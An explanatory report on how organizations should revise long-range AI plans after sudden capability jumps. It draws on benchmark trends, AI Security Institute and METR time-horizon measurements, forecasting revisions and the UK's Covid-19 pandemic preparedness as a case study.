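# How organizations should revise long-range AI plans after sudden capability jumps

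## What is a capability jump, and which parts of a long-range plan can it break?

A capability jump is an advance in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that goes well beyond the trend of past progress. Governments, companies and other organizations make AI plans that run for several years, such as national strategies, school curricula, security budgets and AI developers' safety policies. Each plan assumes, explicitly or not, what AI systems will be able to do in its later years. A jump can make those assumptions outdated within a week, and the organization then has to decide how much of the rest of the plan is outdated too.

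The jumps mostly come from labs, the field's word for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main products are general-purpose models, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model can lose the label without changing, as more capable models appear.

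Outsiders learn how capable a model is largely from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems. Planners can make forecasts by extending the trend in several years of benchmark scores. A benchmark saturates when leading models score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish them or find their limits. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organization RAND, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The benchmarks behind a five-year plan's forecasts will therefore usually saturate before the plan ends.

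### What a plan is made of

A long-range plan contains goals, key assumptions, forecasts, scheduled actions and commitments. Planning documents often don't distinguish between these. "AI will draft a quarter of all decisions by 2030" could be a goal, a forecast or a commitment, and a capability jump affects each of those differently.

Take an invented labour ministry that pays unemployment benefit and adopts a plan for 2026 to 2030.

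| Part | In the ministry's plan | After a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claimants get correct decisions quickly | Stands |
| Key assumption (one whose failure would force a major change in the plan) | Until 2030, AI can draft a decision but cannot handle a whole case | May fail, along with whatever rests on it |
| Forecast | AI's drafts will need no correction in 10% of cases in 2026 and 25% in 2030 | Wrong at once |
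| Scheduled actions | Buy a drafting tool in 2027; train caseworkers to check AI output in 2028 | Need sorting one by one |
| Commitment | Nobody loses a benefit unless a named official has approved it | Depends on the reason behind it |

Forecasts go out of date faster than any other part of a plan, even in years without a capability jump. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. They treat forecasts as one input to a decision, separate from values, objectives, constraints and tolerance for risk, and point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions. Conversely, a new forecast may change what a goal costs or make possible something the ministry had ruled out, but the ministry still has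 reason to want correct decisions.

Scheduled actions need more care, because only some depend on the broken forecast. If models can suddenly handle a whole case, the drafting tool is a waste of money, but training people to check AI output becomes more valuable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a paper on how scientific institutions should prepare for AI, makes the same distinction for the opposite surprise, a sudden halt in progress. Predictions that agents will move far ahead of people would fail, but changes to how researchers check, publish and credit results would keep their value, since today's models already make them necessary.

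Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security measures follow evidence about capabilities, that workforce changes follow observed effects in the labour market, and that investment in innovation continue whatever the forecast. For the ministry, that means bringing a security review forward as soon as the jump is clear, but leaving staffing alone until casework has changed. Staffing should wait because strong test results don't guarantee reliable work. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) warns public bodies against treating excellent benchmark scores as institutional reliability, because leading systems that excel in difficult domains still fail at simpler things, such as some kinds of counting or recovering from an error in a long task.

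Whether the commitment still holds depends on why the ministry made it. If it promised human approval because the models of 2025 made too many mistakes, better models weaken the reason for the promise. If it wanted claimants to have an accountable person to appeal to, that reason still stands. The promise may even become more important, since an official approving ten times as many machine-drafted refusals will find it easy to stop reading them. If the plan records the promise without the reason, later readers can't tell which case applies.

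Key assumptions are the part of a plan that organizations most easily forget. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, rests on one. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. This threshold works as a proxy for ability as long as the most capable models also take the most computation to train. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less computation than the threshold, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

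The disclosure did more damage to other plans. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the consequence for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let algorithmic advances become public because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If strong models need far less computing power than Plan A's designers thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous much sooner. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more. Plan A's assumption about which clusters need watching looks badly weakened, though perhaps not refuted.

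### How to measure a jump

Whether an advance is sudden depends on what it is compared with. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, examined ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies to learn how often progress leaps. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolation, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. Measuring in years allows comparison between things that otherwise share no scale, such as ship tonnage and chess ratings. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is classed as moderate, and anything above that as large. It is robust if the old trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. The investigation found ten events that were both large and robust in a set of 38 trends, which the group had picked because they looked likely to contain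 leaps.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to calculate the size of a discontinuity in years. The calculation needs at least two earlier points to establish a trend. The planner decides the old trend's shape and rate, works out how many years of progress at that rate the new result represents, and subtracts the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800, the gain is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

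AI measures tend to grow by a percentage, which calls for logarithms. Say the record on some test is 100 and has been growing 40% a year. Next year's record should be 140. Instead a new model reaches 1,000. The question is how many more years of 40% growth it would have taken to get from 140 to 1,000, that is, the t for which 140 × 1.4^t = 1,000:

t = ln(1000/140) / ln(1.4) ≈ 1.966 / 0.336 ≈ 5.8 years

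The subtraction method gives the same answer, since going from 100 to 1,000 should have taken 6.8 years at the earlier rate but took one. Anyone writing a five-year plan when the record was 100 would have expected it to reach 1,000 after the plan ended, but it did so in the first year.

The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. If the planner had fitted a straight line to the same history, rising 40 points a year, next year's expected record would still be 140, but the jump to 1,000 would equal 21.5 years of progress. AI Impacts found the same problem with the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships, which shows many discontinuities against linear or exponential trends but none larger than ten years against a hyperbolic one. Planners would be wise to write down the assumed shape before a jump happens, when nobody yet has a stake in the result.

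A jump is measured against the trend, not the plan. A ministry that assumed the record would stay at 100 would be surprised to find it at 196 after two years and 538 after five, even though no jump had occurred. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* takes roughly this view of recent history. It argues that capability has improved predictably with computing power and data for six years, so institutions can plan for it, even though researchers dispute whether particular abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them.

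Actual AI jumps, on this measure, have been a matter of months. The best-studied case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put the model about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) uses a broader index of general ability. It reads scores by eye from Anthropic's chart, about 153 for the company's previous best model and 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months, so the model came about four months early. The figure in the article's title is instead based on the ratio of the new slope to the old one, which gives 8.6 months of progress in two, or more than six months early.

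None of this would count even as "moderate" on a scale designed to measure centuries of progress in bridges and ships. But for an organization that revises its forecasts once a year, seven months is more than half the warning it expected.

If a measure has always been zero, any success counts as infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts handles such firsts separately. When a headline announces "the first AI to do X", the sensible response is to look for a broader measure with some history. Organizations can also be misled by watching the wrong measure. Labs track pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three successive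 Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, so anyone tracking only loss would have missed the improvement.

### Three surprises that look alike

When a plan fails in the same month that AI makes the news, the cause may have little to do with a capability jump. Planners confuse three situations, and each one damages a different part of the plan.

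An outside event can overturn the plan, as Covid-19 did in 2020. Money, staff and priorities suddenly shift, breaking the plan's assumptions about them, though its forecasts of what AI can do may still be sound. The public can also suddenly notice and adopt an ability that largely existed already, which is most of what happened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This breaks assumptions about how many pupils, employees or fraudsters have the tool. Adoption follows its own course and varies by country. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The same model can therefore break a plan in one country and leave a similar plan in another unaffected.

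The ability itself jumps only in the remaining case, so only that case requires replacing the capability forecasts. Planners can identify it with the test above, by checking whether the measured results departed from their own trend or something else changed around them.

A real event can combine a jump in ability with a surge in spending. After Mythos Preview, the number of serious software flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautioned that spending could explain much of this rise, because Anthropic had also put up to $100 million in usage credits into a programme for hunting such flaws, and earlier models were already good at finding them. The jump in ability was clear in writing code that exploits known flaws. A security team that also treated the rise in recorded flaws as a jump in ability would have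 revised its forecast for finding flaws unnecessarily.

### Two opposite errors

After a real capability jump, an organization can make the mistake of ignoring the new evidence or of discarding its whole plan. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem for policymakers, the "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The organization's problem is narrower because it already has a plan and must decide what to do with it.

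Organizations rarely decide outright to ignore evidence of a capability jump. They put off responding because the next review may be ten months away, the benchmark may be flawed, or the lab has a product to sell. Some of those doubts will be correct. But Sarma and colleagues warn against basing plans on futures that are comfortable and seem probable, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* explains that an institution that wrongly expects progress to level off, and waits, faces larger changes with less time to make them.

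Discarding the plan throws out goals and promises that the failed forecast didn't refute, along with preparations that never depended on it. This is appealing because it feels more like taking the news seriously, and it can also be convenient. An organization that finds a commitment burdensome will be tempted to justify dropping it by announcing that the world has changed, which will be true after a jump even if the change has no bearing on that commitment.

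California can revise the computing threshold in its AI law, SB 53, without abandoning the law's purpose. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than the current threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, so leaving the number unchanged would let capable models escape the law, but the disclosure doesn't undermine the law's purpose or justify repealing it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more of the company's own models under regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

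## How can planners tell a one-off step from a faster trend?

After a capability jump, progress may continue from the new level at its old rate, which would make the jump a one-off step. Or the rate itself may have risen for good, and the jump was an early sign of a faster trend. When the jump first appears, planners can't tell which has happened from the score alone, because it fits both explanations. But history gives them some idea of how often jumps happen and what tends to follow them.

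### What usually follows a leap

AI Impacts found ten century-sized leaps, which fell in 12 of its 38 trends (32%). Such leaps were still rare, at about one per trend per thousand years, and only 1.4% of new data points qualified. Those points accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend.

These figures are probably too high, because the researchers were looking for leaps. They gathered candidates such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for a measure with enough historical data. Technologies that improved steadily were less likely to be included, so AI Impacts treats its rate as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. There is also a smaller bias in the other direction, since the group followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed leaps outside that period.

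AI Impacts' count of discontinuities is a poor guide to AI jumps worth a few months of progress, because it includes only jumps worth at least ten years. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the two AI trends it examined, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image-recognition error rates from 2010 to 2012.

What happened after the leaps is more useful. By the group's quick count, which it wanted to check further, the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record high temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a compound called YBa2Cu3O7 put the record 140 years ahead of trend, and from about then it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, roughly fourteen times as fast. No such speed-up followed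 the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but it lost money, and nobody built a bigger ship for some forty years.

It helps to ask what caused a jump and whether that cause will keep operating. The superconductor belonged to a newly discovered family of materials with many more members to test. The *Great Eastern* came from one engineer's ambition, and it did little to make the next ship easier to build.

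These counts also give a rough starting probability that a jump marks a change of rate. Of the 20 trends with a discontinuity, 14 (70%) had a change of rate alongside one. But those 20 trends contained 88 discontinuities, so as few as 16% of individual jumps could have come with a change of rate.

### How Britain's estimate of AI hacking changed

The best-documented attempt to tell a one-off step from a faster trend in AI is *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

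AISI collects self-contained hacking tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, and records how long a human expert would need for each. More than a third of these times come from experts doing the tasks, and the rest are expert estimates. From a model's successes and failures, AISI calculates its time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes of human expert work, however long the model itself took. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) so that it can compare models from different years. It then fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

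The November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 8 months, which the UK government published in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the speed-up didn't depend on any one model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both scored well above the 4.7-month curve. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

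AISI made its February estimate internally, so a planner who took the eight-month figure from the December report could easily have still been using it in May. By then, AISI had nearly halved that figure and begun to doubt the new one.

AISI's difficulty came partly from its test, which had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI could therefore tell that both models were above the curve but not how far above, which a planner would want to know when comparing the next model with them.

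Checking whether a related skill also jumped can help. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tracks time horizons for software work. When AISI recalculated METR's trend at 80% reliability, it found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. Mythos Preview far exceeded the hacking trend but barely changed the software one. That looks more like a step in one skill than a faster trend overall, although the model was close to the limit of what METR could measure.

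Other researchers had already found faster progress in AI hacking before Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method with ten professional security experts and got a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Analysts can therefore get a slower or faster trend from the same data, depending on the year they start from.

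In *More compute, more capability*, from around the start of July 2026, AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. This made the fitted trend for models from the previous year about 60% steeper. One recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the estimate at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a fixed cap understates their ability more with each generation. Applying the 60% increase to the 4.7-month doubling time would shorten it to about 2.9 months, but this is only a rough indication because AISI measured the increase on a narrower set of models.

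The newest evidence shows a large advance but not its rate, because the results went from no successes to all successes. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off for the test, broke into it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The official response from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), suggests both a step and a continuing trend, with "step change" in its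 title and "unrelenting progress" in the line beneath.

### Software trends and the ruler behind them

METR's series is longer than AISI's and covers a broader skill, so it is a good place to check whether an apparent change of rate comes from the models or from the measurement. The headline number in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures their length mostly by paying skilled professionals to do them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the chance of success at each task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon cannot do everything a person does in two hours, because METR's tasks are tidy and automatically scored, and agents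 do worse on messy work.

METR had estimated that AI models' time horizons double every seven months. In January 2026 it re-ran the analysis on a new set of tasks that included more long ones. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a LessWrong post, the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the top model's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time fell by about a fifth because METR changed how it measured the models, not because the models had changed.

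AI time horizons can also start growing faster when underlying ability is still improving at the same pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AIs, so a model that can do one can do most of the others. A tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a trend passing through the 2-to-30-minute range will appear to accelerate. A planner who sees a jump should check which part of the scale it crossed.

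The slope is nevertheless more reliable than the individual points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling every 131 days, that would shift the date on which models reach any particular task length by about five months. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

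In its original paper of March 2025, METR also compared curve shapes and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That supports a constant doubling time up to then, but the test can't show whether it continued with later models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and described the capabilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

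### How much the answer matters to a plan

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in horizon over the life of a plan. In 24 months, a horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 8-fold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. A security team that starts from one-hour tasks would prepare for tasks that take a working day in the first case and most of a working week in the second.

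Planners usually need the calculation the other way round, from an ability that would break the plan to the date when it arrives. If that ability is G times the present horizon, and a one-off step has multiplied the horizon by S, then:

months to the goal = doubling time × log₂(G ÷ S)

A goal 16 times away is four doublings away. A fourfold step covers two of them at once.

| Assumption | Goal 16 times away | Goal 256 times away |
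|---|---|---|
| Old trend (8 months), no step | 32 months | 64 months |
| Fourfold step, then the old trend | 16 months | 48 months |
| Faster trend (4.7 months), no step | about 19 months | about 38 months |
| Fourfold step and the faster trend | about 9 months | about 28 months |

The step alone brings the nearer goal forward more than the faster trend alone does, but the faster trend has the larger effect on the distant goal. The two have equal effects for a goal about 29 times the starting level, which either would reach in about 23 months. An organization with a one-year plan should therefore care mostly about the size of the step, while getting the trend right matters more to one with a five-year plan. This may be one reason a security team and a national strategy unit can disagree about how alarming the same result is.

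### What one more data point buys, and what it costs

Bayes' rule shows how far a new result should move a planner. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a planner gives a 30% chance to a faster trend and 70% to a one-off step. Then another strong result comes in, of a kind that would turn up with probability 0.6 if the trend is faster and 0.2 if it isn't. The chance of a faster trend becomes:

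(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56%

Another equally strong result would raise it to 79%. One such result would raise a 10% prior to only 25%, but a 50% prior to 75%. Because two planners can reason correctly from the same evidence and still end up with one above 50% and the other below, a plan should record the prior as well as the conclusion.

A planner may have to wait months for a result that strong, because the old trend and the faster one start from the same level after the jump and diverge slowly. The faster one is 20% higher after three months, 44% higher after six and about twice as high after a year. Individual models also scatter around any trend. If, again for illustration, that scatter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a model that lands exactly on the faster line after six months is only 1.7 times as likely under the faster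 trend as under the old one. For a model on the faster line, that ratio reaches 3 after a little over eight months.

With both a fourfold step and a faster trend, the goal 16 times away arrives in about nine months. A planner who waits for one result strong enough to raise their estimate from 30% to 56% will get it only about a month before the ability arrives.

Planners can tell sooner if they have results from several models. If the models' errors are independent, two models that both land on the faster line after six months give nearly the same threefold evidence as one after eight (1.7 × 1.7 is about 3). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from different labs, which makes their errors more independent, but AISI tested them on the same six long tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI, both scores are too high.

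Waiting for more data also has a benefit, because it gives planners more confidence in a new trend. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. Only six data points supported this, so it was defensible to keep using the seven-month figure. Ten months later, the January 2026 revision gave a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, which was within the earlier range. Over ten months, a seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by 2.7 and a 4.3-month doubling by 5. The post also gives a reason why the fast rate might not last. Labs had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that increase must slow once the spending takes up a large share of their computing budget.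 If so, the faster trend would last a couple of years and then fade.

Waiting for the next result is useful only if it could change the decision. If preparing has a fixed cost and prevents a loss only when the trend really is faster, it is worthwhile when the probability of a faster trend times the loss exceeds the cost. In the example, a strong result raises the probability to 56%, so preparing is worthwhile if the loss is more than 1.8 times the cost. A weak result lowers it to 18%, so the loss must be more than 5.7 times the cost. If the loss is below 1.8 times the cost or above 5.7 times, the next result would not change the decision.

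Suppose a security review would cost the invented labour ministry €1 million and could prevent a €20 million breach. The ministry should start it now, because the review would be worth doing even if the next model disappoints. Reorganizing its caseworkers around AI might save only three times what it costs, so the next model's results could determine whether to go ahead. The ministry could reasonably wait a few months for them if the delay costs little.

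### Whether forecasters moved far enough

Experts have to make the same judgement, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. In the surveys of AI researchers that RAND's scenario study cites, the thirteen-year shift to 2047 came between a wave before ChatGPT's release and one after it. Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but one that moves thirteen years in one year was badly off in at least one wave. The researchers may have underrated the technology beforehand, or reacted partly to ChatGPT's fame, since most of its abilities already existed.

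Short-range forecasts give clearer answers. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster explains a prediction of the best model's 50% software horizon at the end of 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat under 20 hours, but recent progress had looked faster, so the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. Then METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, at about 12 hours. From there, even the old seven-month doubling time would give over 30 hours by December, and the 131-day doubling time would give about 60. The forecaster had noticed the faster trend but given it too little weight. The forecast is hard to score because METR's tests stopped being reliable at 16 hours.

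Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the largest recent forecast revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and forecast when an AI will be good enough at research that a lab would rather keep it than its entire human research staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. It put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4%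 chance.

When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, planners have good reason to doubt the model as well as its inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They also checked their new date with methods that don't depend on the full model. Even with no further speed-up, a straight-line extrapolation of the recent pace gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in its parameters. An extrapolation of how much more productive lab staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028. The spread between these dates matters more to a planner than any one of them, because the methods make different assumptions about whether progress will keep accelerating.

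Planners can overreact to a jump. The day after METR's assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, showed that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Readers could easily overlook that condition. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment, which put the speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. The public version of the assessment leaves out most of the strongest evidence, at Anthropic's insistence.

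Among the forecasts that can now be partly checked, people have mostly revised in the right direction but by too little. Some of this pattern comes from selection, since forecasters whose dates turned out too early have less reason to write about being surprised by AI progress. Planners can still guard against the error in the software forecast, where the forecaster averaged the old trend with the new one and ended up close to the old one. That approach suits a new trend that might fade, but not one that is compounding.

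A calculation by Lifland and colleagues shows how a second measurement can move a forecast later. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because the two points, six months apart, fixed the speed-up's growth rate at a lower value than the November figure alone had implied.

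## What happened to pandemic plans when Covid-19 arrived?

Governments that revise their plans too slowly can lose lives. The best-documented recent example is the United Kingdom's response to Covid-19. The pandemic was an outside event and not a capability jump, but it left ministers with the same problem, a long-range plan whose key assumptions had just failed. The evidence is unusually full because the UK set up a public inquiry that could compel testimony. Its chair, Hallett (2024), drew on more than 18,000 documents and 68 witnesses in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*. She concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, although in 2019 people in Britain and abroad had widely believed it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

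### A strategy built around influenza

The Department of Health published the UK's only pandemic strategy in November 2011. Hallett accepted its goals, which were to limit the harm to health, society and the economy and to keep the public's trust, but she objected to its key assumptions. Officials had written the strategy for influenza and expected it to adapt to other respiratory diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They also assumed that containing a new virus abroad or on arrival would almost certainly be impossible, and that planners could not count on local measures even to buy time.

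The strategy's numbers followed from that belief. Planners supposed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of the sick would die. For the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020, that means:

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. When officials called the country well prepared, they meant it could manage that many deaths, not prevent them. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their lives and would rely on the public to follow its advice voluntarily.

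The 2011 strategy was itself a revision after a surprise, the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* traces the later overconfidence to that experience, after which planners focused on reducing the effects of a spread they thought inevitable.

The national risk assessments made this look safe. For each danger, officials chose a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event, and departments planned against it. The 2019 assessment had two such scenarios for infectious disease. One assumed that an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people, and the other that a new disease other than influenza would kill 200. The second figure came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that spread to many countries but never became a pandemic. The government's expert committee had cautioned that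 it could not estimate how likely or how severe such a disease would be. No scenario covered a disease like Covid-19, which was new and was not influenza but spread like it.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. The system relied instead on identifying useful capabilities and adapting them quickly. Hallett rejected other witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and a second coronavirus, MERS, had already shown that such an outbreak was possible. Hammond's point about staff capacity is fair, but her approach works only if there are existing capabilities to adapt.

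Matt Hancock, UK health secretary from July 2018, argued that the belief that a pandemic's spread couldn't be stopped did far more damage than the decision to plan for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but an exercise held two years before he took office supports his argument.

### Lessons that nobody acted on

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Britain's strategy had been written for influenza, so the country was unprepared even for the disease it had planned for. The simulation began in the outbreak's seventh week, so nobody practised stopping the virus early.

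Eight months earlier, Exercise Alice had simulated a MERS outbreak in England that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and its officials did not complete the briefing paper or the quarantine comparison.

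The lessons from Cygnus did reach ministers. In February 2017 a committee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, agreed that officials should consider more radical ways to slow transmission, study a range of pandemic scenarios and ask whether non-essential workers should stay at home. The board created to follow up left all three out of its work plan. It then held no meetings for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

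Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told the inquiry that the Brexit preparations had left the government "match fit" for Covid-19, with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. The preparations did improve the government's knowledge of supply chains and its medicine stocks. But the pandemic work was already late before the year without meetings. It was due in early 2018, and in April 2018 ministers moved the next progress report to 2019.

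Officials did not revise the strategy during the same nine years. They proposed only a minor "refresh" in 2018 and again in 2019. In Wales, work stalled partly because officials were waiting for the UK government to update the document first. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, told Hallett that critical documents like this should carry an expiry date, after which someone must review them from first principles, and she agreed.

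### What filled the gap

The strategy already called for flexible plans that would work in a wide range of scenarios, and its principles included a proportionate response. But nobody had built what an adapted response would need. Public Health England, the agency responsible for health protection, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease. Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, said that mass testing and mass contact tracing had never been part of its plans. England's new centres for dangerous airborne diseases routinely had eight beds in total. The health department had also shelved its research on how East Asian countries ran quarantines when it prioritised its workload. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had to build a system for testing, tracing and isolating people from scratch.

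According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), the government neither used nor adapted its 2011 pandemic strategy, and eventually abandoned both the document and the thinking behind it. Hancock called the strategy "woefully inadequate". On 23 March 2020 the government ordered people by law to stay at home, a measure far beyond anything in the strategy.

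Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry officials had improvised lockdown, with no guidelines on when to impose it and no clear idea of what it would achieve. The Treasury had no plan for it either. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said no western finance ministry had one, as far as he knew, because nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China did it. Official risk assessments had also left out the side effects of the response. The UK's output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, the largest drop on record, partly because of the lockdown.

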